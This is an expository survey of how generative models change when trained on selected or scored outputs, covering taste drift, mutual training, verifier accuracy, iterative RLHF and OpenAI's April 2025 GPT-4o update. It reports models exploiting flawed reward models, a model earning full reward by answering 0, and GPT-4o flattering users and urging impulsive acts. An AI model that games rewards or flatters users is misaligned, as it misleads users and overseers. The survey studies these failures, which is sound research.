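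The later history of "delve" does not fit the taste equation. Its use began to fall in mid-2024, eventually to 15 percent below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35 percent below it in a sample across all subjects. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it was known as a sign of AI text. OpenAI's later models also used it less. "Boast" and "meticulous", which attracted less attention, stayed above their estimates. In the equation, tastes can only move toward the model's output, and the alternatives that Wei and colleagues discuss change only how fast they move. If tastes in the two-output example moved away from whatever the model mostly produced, the even split would become stable and the lock-in would disappear.

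Evidence that users and models change each other in a loop is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. By their main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at all three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. But over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the team followed the most active users individually, all six estimates of the effect were negative, but only two were statistically significant. The team does not know why the drops occurred, and new versions differ from old ones in many ways besides having learned from more recent users.

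None of these studies measures β, the share of people's tastes that changes with each generation of a model, so the experiments' value of 0.01 is a guess. In the two-output example, the outcome depends on whether β is above or below about 0.3.

The theory treats the reference distribution p_ref as fixed, but newly collected human text may already be influenced by the model. Abdulhai and colleagues asked three language models to revise 86 student essays from 2021. The students' own revisions had changed the meaning slightly and in different directions, while the models' revisions changed it much more and in a common direction, even when they were told to correct only the grammar. Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent reference for training. A developer who wants a fixed reference may therefore have to rely on text from before these models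 came into wide use, which contains nothing about later events.

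## Several models trained on each other's selected outputs

The text and pictures a developer collects may also come from other companies' models, whose users made their own selections. In one common case, a captioner describes pictures, an image generator trains on the captioned pictures, and a new captioner later trains on the generator's pictures. Zhang and colleagues analyse pairs of models that train on each other's outputs in this way. Selection raises the average reward in every round of a single loop with one fixed preference, but with two models, more selection for one can lower the long-run reward of either.

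### Mutual training without selection

Gao and Li (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models*, had already studied a text model and an image model that train each other without human choices. Their text model assigns a probability to each text in a fixed set. Their image model has one normal distribution of pictures for each text. In each update, the text model samples N texts and the image model draws a picture for each. The text model then computes how likely each text is to have produced each picture, and averages these values over the pictures to get its new probabilities. The image model refits the mean and spread of its pictures for every text.

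Both models lose variety. If the image model stays fixed, the text model ends up producing a single text, unless all texts lead to the same distribution of pictures. The expected probability that two sampled texts differ falls by at most a fraction 1/N per update, so with N = 100 it takes at least 69 updates to halve. If the text model stays fixed, the spread of the pictures shrinks exponentially.

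When the text model and the picture model both learn, each speeds up the other's collapse. As the pictures for a text become more alike, each picture identifies its text more clearly, and the text model loses variety at close to the maximum rate. Rare texts also get fewer pictures per round, so their pictures lose variety sooner. Gao and Li prove that a steady supply of outside texts and pictures keeps both kinds of variety above zero. The collapse comes from finite samples, as it does for a single model without selection.

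### The loop with selection, and what "backfires" means

In the framework of Zhang and colleagues, each of two models trains on real data, unselected synthetic data and synthetic data that users selected by the Luce choice rule. Let α be the real share and h the selected share. Some of the synthetic data, both selected and unselected, come from the other model. Each model has its own reward, so the two groups of users may want different things, as groups in a single loop may, but here each group uses a different product. The models may retrain at the same time or in turn. Each new model minimises an average loss on its training data rather than copying the data exactly.

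A stable point is a pair of models that retraining leaves unchanged, because each already fits the data the pair produces as well as it can. The captioner's alignment J is the average reward of its captions for a fixed set of evaluation pictures. Selection "backfires" if adding a little more selected data, with the amounts of all other data held fixed, lowers J at the stable point.

This applies only to a small change from one particular mixture. It does not imply that the captioner would perform better with no selection, and a different evaluation set could give a different result. In their plain-language summary, Zhang and colleagues claim only that human curation does not always improve alignment when models interact.

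### When the loop settles

The convergence theorem rests on three assumptions:

- *Strong convexity.* Plotted against the model's parameters, the loss is a bowl that curves upward everywhere by at least an amount γ. It therefore has exactly one lowest point.
- *Smoothness.* A small change in a training example or in the parameters changes the slope of the loss by at most L times as much.
- *Distribution sensitivity.* If the parameters of the two models change by a distance d, the training data move by at most ε · d. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance over which one must shift the points of one distribution to obtain the other.

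Together, these limit how far retraining can carry a disturbance. If the pair of models changes by d, the captioner's best parameters change by at most s · d, where s = Lε/γ. Let u be the same quantity for the generator. The theorem defines

κ = max{ (u + 2s)/(1 − s), (s + 2u)/(1 − u), s + u }

and proves that if κ < 1, there is a single stable point, and the distance to it shrinks at least by the factor κ in each round. For two equally responsive models, this means that s and u must both be below one quarter. The condition is this strict because it allows the order of retraining to change from round to round. If both models always retrain at the same time, s + u < 1 is enough.

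A second result replaces the sensitivity assumption with a minimum share of real data in both models' training data. The constants in the proof always put this minimum above 75 percent. With pools of four, it exceeds 95 percent even if outputs and rewards change no faster than the inputs and parameters behind them.

Deep networks violate strong convexity. Swapping two neurons inside a network gives different parameters but the same outputs, so the lowest loss cannot be at a single point. Training also stops before reaching a minimum and uses finite samples, which the theory leaves out. Smoothness is easier to defend. Zhang and colleagues argue that networks built from standard parts change at a limited rate as long as inputs and parameters stay within bounds. But that limit may be very large, and the sensitivity of a large model's training data is hard to check.

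### How extra selection travels through the two models

Suppose the captioner's developer adds more user-selected captions to its training data. Training on these captions alone would move the captioner's parameters in some direction d. The captioner's new captions then change the generator's training data, which changes the generator's pictures, and the captioner later learns from those pictures. The long-run shift in the captioner's parameters is the sum of the initial shift and the shifts caused by each later round of this feedback.

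If M describes what happens to a change on one trip through the generator and back, and the models respond linearly, the sum is

d + M·d + M²·d + … = (I − M)⁻¹ · d,

where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. The general theorem has a sensitivity matrix S in the place of (I − M)⁻¹. It gives the self-influence, which is the effect of more selection on the captioner's own alignment, as

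dJ/dh = ⟨∇J, S·d⟩ / (1 − h).

∇J is the direction in parameter space that raises the captioner's reward fastest. The inner product ⟨ , ⟩ is positive when two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. The divisor 1 − h accounts for extra selected data diluting everything else, and it cannot change the sign.

The cross-influence is the effect on the generator's alignment:

dJ_gen/dh = ⟨∇J_gen, S_gen·C·d⟩ / (1 − h).

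The matrix C maps a change in the captioner to the resulting change in the generator, and S_gen adds the effects that follow in later rounds of retraining. A corollary in the paper gives this effect the wrong sign. The sign used here matches the theorem and the paper's discussion of its experiments.

Self-influence can be negative because d already points away from higher reward, which can happen when much of the selected data comes from the other model, whose users have opposite tastes. It can also be negative when d points toward higher reward but the echoes turn the total shift more than 90 degrees away from ∇J. Zhang and colleagues prove that the echoes don't reverse the sign of the first push if the angle between d and ∇J is small enough. This limit depends on the strength of the coupling but never exceeds 45 degrees.

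Echoes can reverse the effect only if the models differ in at least two features that affect each other. If they differ in only one, M is a single number m, which lies between −1 and 1 when the loop converges, so 1/(1 − m) is positive and the effect keeps its sign.

### An example in which more selection lowers the reward

Suppose captions vary in detail, which raises their evaluation score, and in vividness, which doesn't affect it. Users tend to select captions that are detailed but plain, so a rise of 10 percentage points in the selected share might increase detail by 0.1 and reduce vividness by 0.2. The generator's pictures keep half of each feature. The generator also draws busier pictures for vivid captions, so each unit of vividness in a caption adds half a unit of detail to the picture. The captioner then describes these pictures, so its next captions inherit their features, and selection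 pushes those captions the same way again.

| Retraining cycle | Change in vividness | Change in detail (the reward) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.30 | +0.05 |
| 3 | −0.35 | −0.03 |
| 4 | −0.38 | −0.09 |
| 5 | −0.39 | −0.13 |
| long run | −0.40 | −0.20 |

In the second cycle, for example, captions get 0.1 from selection, 0.05 from the detail the generator passed on, and −0.1 from the plainer wording, which adds up to 0.05. A developer who evaluated the captioner after one round would conclude that the extra selection had worked. An isolated captioner would have kept the gain of 0.1.

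The condition for a reversal is simple here. Let the generator retain a fraction k of each feature and add c units of detail per unit of vividness, and let selection cost v units of vividness for each unit of detail gained. The long-run change in detail is then proportional to

1/(1 − k) − c·v/(1 − k)²,

which is negative when c·v > 1 − k. In the example, c·v is 1 and 1 − k is 0.5. The more the generator retains, the weaker the link between vividness and detail needs to be.

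The generator's pictures lose 0.3 units of detail in the long run, even though neither its developer nor either group of users did anything differently. The cross-influence is negative if the generator's users like detailed pictures and positive if they like uncluttered ones.

Zhang and colleagues give their own example, also with a text model and an image model, in which the first push raises the reward but the stable point lowers it. But each trip through the two models multiplies one kind of disturbance by −1.64, so the loop swings more and more widely and never reaches the stable point. The example therefore illustrates the formula, but nobody would observe the reversal.

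The example with captions converges, but its coupling is too strong to satisfy κ < 1, the condition under which the theorem guarantees convergence. When a linear pair of this kind does satisfy it, each trip shrinks every change to less than one sixteenth of its size, so echoes can turn the total shift by less than four degrees. They can then reverse the effect of selection on the reward only if d and ∇J are almost perpendicular, which means that selection hardly affected the reward in the first place. Strong reversals occur in loops for which the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence, although these loops may well converge.

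Real data limit both the harm and the benefit of training on selected outputs. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough real data for convergence, a model's alignment differs from that of a model trained only on real data by at most a constant times the synthetic share, 1 − α. They also suggest that developers use the influence formulas as a warning system, by making small changes to the data and measuring how both models respond. If the predicted effect is negative, a developer could add real data or use less of the other model's selected data. Estimating S for large networks remains unsolved because it requires inverting a huge matrix of second derivatives estimated from noisy samples.

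### The experiment with normal distributions

The first experiment extends the paper's linear example. Each model is a vector of 24 numbers, grouped into 12 pairs. The second model shrinks each pair and rotates it by a fixed angle between −80 and 85 degrees. A coupling scale t, between 0.05 and 1, controls how much of the first model's output gets through. The selected share of the first model is 0.4, and the loop runs for 100 rounds.

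At a coupling scale of t = 0.2, more selection for the first model raised both models' rewards. At t = 0.9, it raised the first model's reward but lowered the second's. The immediate effect favored higher reward for both models at every coupling scale, so the echoes must have caused the second model's decline. The influence formula matched the exact derivative, and finite-sample estimates came closer to it as the sample size grew from 4 to 64.

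This confirms the algebra for cross-influence, but neither of these scales produced the reversal that the paper's title suggests, in which a model's own reward falls. The shape of the curves also depends partly on the choice of rewards. Each reward subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared length of the parameter vector. Since the stable point moves in a straight line as h grows, the reward plotted against h is a downward-opening parabola, which falls if h can grow large enough.

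### Warm and cool pictures

The second experiment used two small diffusion models that generate CIFAR-10 images of a requested class. Both were first trained on 25,000 real images. A formula, rather than human participants, made the selections. One model's reward favoured warm colours (red to yellow) and the other's favoured cool ones (cyan to blue). Each reward was three times a score for the share of strongly coloured pixels in the preferred range, minus a weaker penalty for departing from the average brightness and contrast of real images in each colour channel.

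At first, each model trained on 8,000 images per round, half of them real and half selected. The team then added 2,000 selected images per round for the warm model, which raised the selected share of its training data to 60 percent. After 54 rounds, they compared average rewards on 5,000 fixed evaluation examples for six levels of exchange between the models.

| Setting | Warm model's synthetic data from the cool model | Cool model's synthetic data from the warm model | Effect of more selection on the warm model's reward |
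|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0% | 100% | rose |
| A2 | 20% | at least 40% | rose |
| A3 | at most 30% | at least 40% | rose |
| A4 | over 30% | less than in A3 | fell |
| A5 | 20% | 30% | rose, but less than in A2 |
| A6 | 70% | 80% | little change |

The reversal in A4 is the paper's main evidence that selection can harm the model it is meant to help. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to conflicting data. Some of the 2,000 added images came from the cool model, so the additional selection no longer pushed clearly toward warm colours. Meanwhile, the cool model's reward rose. Both changes would follow if the exchange had made the warm model's selected images cooler on average than the real images they diluted. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the team did not measure which way selection pushed these networks.

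The difference between A2 and A5 shows that the data passed from the warm model to the cool one matters too. The warm model received the same fraction of data from the cool model in both cases. In A2, the cool model had learned more from the warm one, so its images conflicted less with the preferences of the warm model's users.

In A1, where all of the cool model's selected data came from the warm model, the cool model's pictures turned warm and its reward fell. More selection for the warm model made this happen sooner. In A6, the colours swung back and forth in the early rounds, and the final pictures resembled real ones in tone. Each model depended on the other for images in its preferred colour, but the other's users disliked those images, so neither could build up a supply of them. The real data largely determined the outcome. Both rewards stayed low, and more selection made little difference.

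These results are "non-monotonic" only in that the effect of more selection goes from positive to negative to almost zero as the exchange between the models grows. The experiment compared only two selected shares, so it cannot show whether the outcome rises and then falls as selection increases. Each comparison also combines more selection with a lower share of real data. This matches the definition in the theory, but replacing unselected synthetic images with selected ones might have a different effect.

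All six settings appeared to converge with 40 to 50 percent real data, well below the minimum the proof requires, so the theorem's condition seems stricter than necessary. The main evidence for convergence is that the rewards levelled off. The team also reported that its measure of parameter change fell below 0.0001, but the printed formula divides by the squared size of the parameter vector, so for a large network a value this small could still mean a noticeable relative change.

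A higher reward did not mean better pictures, because the easiest way to score well was to fill the frame with a single colour. In A1 and A5, a growing fraction of the pictures were blurred and nearly uniform, with no recognisable object. Zhang and colleagues describe the set-up as a stress test that proves reversals are possible. The test does not measure how often reversals occur with ordinary preferences, which are rarely so directly opposed.

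### When the evaluation cannot detect the effect

The third experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. One learned to summarise long news articles and the other to paraphrase short texts. The summariser's reward favoured summaries of about 12 tokens that covered the article's most frequent words and copied little. The paraphraser's reward favoured paraphrases close to the original's length, with few contractions and moderate copying. Each model trained only on data from the other, with no real data.

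The summariser was therefore trained on short texts but evaluated on long articles, while the reverse was true of the paraphraser. Each model's reward on its own task hardly changed. When the team gave each model the other task's inputs but still scored it with its own reward, the rewards improved. The exchange had changed both models, but mostly on kinds of input that the main evaluation did not include.

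Zhang and colleagues call this preference domain mismatch. They show that if a parameter change barely alters a model's output probabilities on the evaluation inputs, the measured reward can barely change either, however much those probabilities change on other inputs. For example, a company that tests its image model on landscapes might not notice that the model's flower images have shifted toward another company's preferences. The experiment did not vary the selected share, so it provides no evidence on whether more selection helps or harms language models.

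## A learned scorer selects in place of users

Developers who train a model on its own outputs often use software rather than users to select those outputs. The software may be a verifier, which accepts or rejects each output, or a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of outputs to give each one a numerical score. Software can judge millions of outputs quickly and cheaply. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing it. For example, a program can test whether code works even if the model rarely writes working code. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists filters based on the correctness of the final answer, written safety principles, agreement among several samples, and the model's own judgement.

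If a scorer with score s(x) replaces users with reward r(x), the earlier results for a single fixed preference still hold, with s in place of r. The loop then converges on the outputs that the scorer rates highest, including any that it overrates.

### A small error in favour of a rare output

Suppose output A has a true reward of 1 and output B has a true reward of 0, but a reward model scores B 0.2 higher than A. The first model produces B 5 percent of the time, so the odds of B against A start at 1 to 19. With very large pools and the Luce rule, each round multiplies these odds by exp(0.2), or 1.22. The odds become even after log(19)/0.2 = 14.7 rounds, so after 15 rounds the model produces B more often than A.

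| Round | Share of B | Average true reward | Average score (A = 0, B = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 13% | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 28% | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 51% | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 74% | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 96% | 0.04 | 0.19 |

The average true reward equals A's share, so it falls in every round, while the average score rises. A developer who tracks only the score therefore sees steady progress. If users had made the choices, B's share would have dropped below 2 percent in the first round.

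With pairs, B needs 31 rounds to reach a majority. But developers often keep the highest-scoring candidate instead of drawing one by the Luce rule. B then wins every pool in which it appears, however small the scoring error in its favor. With pools of eight, it reaches 34 percent after one round and 96 percent after two.

Real data helps if there is enough of it. Suppose 5 percent of the real data is B, pools are very large and the Luce rule applies. B then settles at 6 percent if half the data in every round is real, but at about 50 percent if only a tenth is.

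### How accurate a verifier must be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how many errors a verifier can make before selection stops helping. In their theory, a generator labels data points from two overlapping normal clusters, and a new linear classifier learns from the labels that the verifier accepts. Let g be the generator's error rate, c the share of correct labels that the verifier accepts, and w the share of wrong labels that it accepts. The accepted labels are then correct and wrong in the ratio (1 − g)·c to g·w, so the correct ones are in the majority exactly when

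g < c/(c + w).

With unlimited data, the new classifier agrees with the best possible one everywhere if g is below this threshold and nowhere if g is above it. If a verifier accepts 90 percent of correct labels and 30 percent of wrong ones, the generator can therefore be wrong up to 75 percent of the time and the new classifier will still match the best possible one. Without selection, the limit is 50 percent.

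This result covers only one round, and it benefits from a model that cannot fit its data exactly. If the generator is wrong 70 percent of the time, 44 percent of the accepted labels are still wrong. A linear classifier can't reproduce these scattered errors, so it fits the correct majority of labels, but a model that copied its training data would repeat the errors.

A copying model improves only through repeated selection. Each round multiplies the ratio of wrong to correct outputs by w/c. With the same verifier, a generator that starts out wrong 90 percent of the time is wrong 25 percent of the time after three rounds. Whenever c exceeds w, the share of wrong outputs shrinks toward zero, however large it was at first. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same boundary, c = w, for reinforcement learning with a noisy verifier. Noise mainly slows learning when c is larger, but wrong answers come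 to dominate when w is larger. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise showed the same boundary.

But an average such as w can hide dangerous exceptions. If this verifier always accepts one particular kind of wrong answer, the ratio of those answers to correct ones grows by 11 percent each round. Even if they start at 1 percent of all answers and the rest are correct, they are the majority after 44 rounds.

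Feng and colleagues also tested selection on a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that computes eigenvalues (characteristic numbers of a matrix). This generator's standard answer was within 1 percent of the truth in 20.2 percent of cases. At least one of its 50 leading candidates was that accurate in 60.4 percent of cases, but the model's own probabilities did not identify which. A new model trained on 10 million unselected outputs did worse than the generator, while selecting outputs with a perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. The new model overtook the generator once c/(c + w) reached about 0.65. The paper calls this close to the generator's error rate, but that rate was about 0.80. A less accurate verifier may have been enough because wrong eigenvalues, unlike wrong yes-or-no labels, can miss in many directions.

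The team generated news summaries with the language model Llama-2 and measured their word overlap with human-written summaries. Training on the 12.5 percent of outputs with the most overlap gave a better model than training on the full set of human summaries. When Llama-2 selected its own most probable summaries, the new model still outperformed the generator. Selection by Llama-3, a better summariser, worked about as well as random selection. A verifier has to recognise the particular generator's mistakes, and being good at the task does not guarantee that it can. The team recommends estimating c/(c + w) before training, which requires a sample of outputs whose quality the developer already knows.

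### A biased verifier with finite samples

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies the loop over many rounds, with a limited number of samples in each. The model is a linear regression, which represents a number y as a weighted sum of features x plus random noise. The true weights are θ*, but the verifier's estimate of them is centred on other weights, θ_c. The verifier accepts a generated example if y is close enough to the prediction from θ_c, so retraining on the accepted examples pulls the model toward θ_c.

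One round can still improve the model, because selection removes part of the random error from the original small dataset. Take a single weight, and measure squared error in units of the noise variance. The estimate from real data has an error of 1/μ², where μ² acts as the number of real observations. With an unbiased verifier and n accepted examples, Theorem 3.1 gives a new error of about

m/n + m²/μ²,

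where m is below 1 and measures how much randomness the selection leaves. Retraining helps if n exceeds m·μ²/(1 − m²). For m = 0.8 and μ² = 100, this means more than 222 accepted examples. A biased verifier adds an error that no amount of generated data removes.

Over many rounds, the verifier determines the result. Theorem 4.1 says that for some ρ below 1, the expected squared distance between the model's weights and θ_c after t rounds is at most

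ρ^(2t) · (initial squared distance) + accumulated sampling error.

If the number of accepted examples grows without limit, the sampling error vanishes and the model converges to θ_c. If the number stays at n, the bound allows a permanent error of up to d·σ²·ρ/(n(1 − ρ²)) for d weights and noise variance σ². A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges but not where it converges. The update is a contraction, so the starting model has no lasting influence, whereas it does in the loop with one fixed preference and exact copying.

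The theorem explains why early gains can reverse. Suppose the first estimate is 1 above the truth, θ_c is 0.3 below it, and each round moves the estimate a fifth of the remaining distance to θ_c. Ignoring sampling error, the model's error shrinks to 0.13 after five rounds and 0.03 after seven, then grows back toward 0.3. If θ_c is instead 0.3 above the truth, the error falls steadily and levels off at 0.3. A developer who does not know the truth can't tell from the verifier's acceptances which case applies.

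In a simulation with a biased verifier, the weights converged to θ_c over 60 rounds, as predicted. The team also trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images. The verifier was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and for each digit the team kept the 10 percent of images that the verifier rated most real. Selecting within each digit stopped the easy digits from crowding out the rest. Quality rose quickly and then levelled off at an FID of 21.2 (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. The verifier had learned from those 60,000 images, so selection passed on information from them. Verifiers trained on fewer images brought smaller gains or made the generator worse.

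The regression theorem tracks only the weights, so it doesn't address diversity. In the digit experiment, Yi and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to the verifier tending to reject variants that were hard for the generator to draw. The theorem also assumes that the true relationship is linear, so it covers errors caused by limited data but not errors caused by a network being unable to represent the right answer.

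### A perfect check and a weak source of answers

A verifier can only choose among answers that the model produces. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a second source of answers, such as human writers, which may be mostly wrong. In each round, the model draws k answers to every prompt, and a perfect check picks out the correct ones. Prompts without a correct answer go to the outside source, which answers at least a share β of them correctly. The next model trains on all correct generated answers so far, plus the outside answers, right and wrong, which get a total weight of v in each round.

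The theorem applies to any language model that fits its training data exactly. If both β and v are positive, the final model answers correctly at least a share 1 − ε of the time, with probability at least 1 − 1/T, after

T ≥ log(2/ε)/β + 2v/(βε) + 1

rounds, provided k is at least (2·log T + log N)/β for N prompts. With 7,000 prompts, β = 0.1 and v = ε = 0.05, this takes 58 rounds of 170 draws per prompt.

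The proof works because the outside source concentrates on progressively fewer and harder prompts. Once it supplies a correct answer to one of them, the next model gives that answer a probability of at least β and is likely to produce it among k draws. The check then accepts the answer, which is permanently added to the training data. The result holds for a finite number of draws but assumes no errors in the check or in fitting. Its most doubtful assumption is that β stays constant, since people who can answer 10 percent of all prompts may be able to answer a far smaller share of the hardest ones.

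The team tested the idea over five rounds with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on GSM8K math problems and MBPP programming tasks. The table gives the percentages of training problems that the model solved in one try and in at least one of several tries.

| Training data | GSM8K, 1 try | GSM8K, 8 tries | MBPP, 1 try | MBPP, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 21.0 | 62.6 | 22.7 | 69.8 |
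| all outputs | 13.9 | 39.3 | 22.7 | 39.6 |
| correct outputs | 49.7 | 72.8 | 62.6 | 69.0 |
| correct outputs and extra answers | 57.4 | 84.3 | 69.0 | 84.0 |

On MBPP, selection alone nearly tripled the model's success rate with one try but barely changed its success rate with 32 tries. The model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, as the theory of exact copying predicts.

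The extra answers, which came from the original Gemma model rather than from people, also raised success over many tries. The team gave that model a fixed number of attempts and used them on the problems that remained unsolved. In the setting shown, the team also checked the answers and kept all the correct ones if there were any, which is more help than the theorem assumes. On new GSM8K problems, selection alone raised accuracy from 21.9 to 37.1 percent, and the extra answers raised it to 44.6 percent. On new MBPP tasks, the extra answers made little difference.

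### When the reward model is retrained too

A reward model becomes less reliable as the chatbot's outputs move away from those the reward model was trained on. In iterative RLHF, developers therefore collect new comparisons of the chatbot's current outputs, retrain the reward model and then train the chatbot again. In the example with A and B, enough new comparisons would show that B is worse. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that this correction can fail when the reward model cannot represent people's preferences accurately everywhere.

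The reward model's score is s(x) = U(x) + error(x), where U(x) is the output's true value. Training the chatbot on s favours outputs with a large positive error as well as those with a high U. The next comparisons then come mostly from the region of overrated outputs. By the time the reward model has corrected its scores there, the chatbot has moved to another region that the reward model scores inaccurately. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse.

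They describe the process as a game in which the chatbot moves first and the reward model responds by retraining. Ordinary RLHF treats the score function as fixed while it improves the chatbot. The full calculation includes a second term, because changing the outputs also changes the next reward model. A chatbot trained with both terms maximises

s(x) + ⟨g, I(x)⟩,

apart from the usual penalty for leaving the starting model. I(x) is the shift in the reward model's parameters caused by a little more training on x, and g is the direction in which parameter changes raise the average score fastest.

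The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds this missing term to the chatbot's training. Computing the term exactly requires inverting an enormous matrix, so the practical versions account only for how training on x would change x's own score. FPO subtracts a penalty if x is overrated, because accurate feedback lowers its score, and adds a bonus if x is underrated.

In its simplest form, the method estimates this change by comparing the last two versions of the reward model. Suppose retraining lowered one answer's score from 3.5 to 3.0 and raised another's from 2.7 to 2.8. Ordinary selection picks the first answer. Adding each change to the current score gives 2.5 and 2.9, so FPO picks the second. This works only if the raters' comparisons are accurate. If raters overrate a kind of answer, retraining raises its score and FPO adds that increase a second time.

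In a simulation with 10-dimensional outputs and a small reward model, ordinary training approached the best output and then drifted away, while FPO reached it. Even without FPO, using a reward model with 256 units per layer instead of 32 largely prevented this collapse. Keeping all past training data also helped substantially, but keeping only the last 500 outputs did not reliably help.

The team then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small chatbot, for 500 steps, keeping the best of eight answers at each step. Another language model compared the trained models' answers to 817 questions that test truthfulness. Excluding ties, a version of FPO that used the true preferences to calculate its correction beat ordinary training 63 percent of the time. The version that compared successive reward models won 55 percent of the time, with 374 ties.

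The second figure is more relevant because a developer does not know the true preferences for every candidate. The first may also partly reflect the test's design. A frozen copy of the original chatbot supplied the "true" preferences by rating answers based on the probability it assigned them, so the correction also kept the chatbot near its starting point. The theory assumes that the reward model's loss has a single well-behaved minimum, but this was false at all 81 points the team checked in the simulation. The approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one computed with the full matrix.

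Simpler precautions also work. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small chatbot over four rounds, with a much larger reward model in place of human raters. It worked best to train each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds, and to restart the chatbot from its original version each time, which limits how far it moves from that version overall. Chatbots that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they learned to exploit a flawed score. Gains diminished after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after four.

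### Gains and lost variety in language models

Gains also level off in other experiments, though at very different speeds. When Yi and colleagues retrained a language model with 135 million parameters on its best news summaries for 15 rounds, quality rose in the early rounds and then stabilised. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this pattern to the gap between a model's usual answers and the best it can pick from several attempts. As training closes this gap, improvement slows exponentially and quality approaches a limit.

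The team measures ability by the probability a model assigns to its own answers, so a model that always gives the same answer scores highest. Counting the problems a model solves is a better measure. In the team's tests, the share of problems solved within a few tries rose, while the share solved within many tries fell slightly, so lost variety may contribute to the plateau. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) reports the same pattern from earlier studies of reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

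In theory, the type of scorer should strongly affect how much variety survives. A verifier that only accepts or rejects gives all correct answers the same score, so a model that exactly copies the accepted outputs preserves the relative proportions of those answers. A reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so repeated selection and retraining should narrow the range of outputs much further.

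Experiments with verifiers partly fit this. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) measured repetition, with higher values meaning more similar outputs. Repetition rose from 0.32 to 0.64 without selection, but was only 0.35 after five rounds when a verifier checked the steps of each solution. Checking only final answers let through solutions in which two mistakes cancelled out, and the model learned the faulty arithmetic.

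Reward-based training can narrow a model's outputs within a few rounds. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes a method that adds new knowledge to a model by training it on preferences among its own outputs. The table shows four variants of the method.

| Variant | Accuracy, round 2 | Accuracy, round 4 | Distinct outputs per 100, round 2 | Distinct outputs per 100, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
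| layers, first reward | 35.4% | 36.5% | 82 | 5 |
| layers, second reward | 34.3% | 39.1% | 85 | 33 |
| modules, first reward | 35.1% | 11.0% | 100 | 63 |
| modules, second reward | 36.6% | 27.6% | 95 | 7 |

In the first two variants, accuracy rose while most of the variety disappeared, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have continued training. In the other two, accuracy peaked in round 2. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) proposes a training method that preserves more of the original variety but follows the verifier less strictly. According to the paper, this poses little risk in theorem proving but is more concerning where the verifier enforces rules of behaviour.

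Scorers fail most clearly when they have no outside information. Some developers reward a model for giving the most common answer among its own samples. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this drives the probability of that answer to 1, whether it is right or wrong. If a model gives the right answer to a question 40 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 45 percent of the time, it ends up always giving that wrong answer.

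In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), accuracy on new problems rose at first, then collapsed just as the model's reward jumped. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example from Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. After 846 training steps, the model worked out the correct mass of sugar for a solution and the correct top speed of a wheel, but gave 0 as its final answer to both questions. Because all its samples agreed on 0, it received the full reward. Majority voting can still produce real gains before such a collapse, and according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the question of when training without correct answers works is unsettled.

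## Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

A model checked only against its own answers gains no new information, but companies that run chatbots constantly receive outside judgements from users. Users rate answers with a thumbs up, thumbs down or heart, accept or reject suggestions, or return the next day. Several companies train on these signals. Their products are closer to the curated loop than experiments with artificial users are, though they still differ from it at almost every step.

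### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was sycophantic: it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. (Researchers often define sycophancy more narrowly. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), it means endorsing a false belief that the user has revealed in the prompt.) OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29 and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on May 2.

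OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to the April 29 post, OpenAI already used such ratings to shape its models, so the new part was probably the separate reward signal. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

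Much of OpenAI's explanation is conjecture, as the company acknowledges in the longer post. It established that the model had become more sycophantic, that the update contained the new reward, and that its review had failed to stop the release. It believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also thinks the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that changes to memory and fresher training data may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post describes retraining the model without the new reward, a test that would have shown how much that reward mattered.

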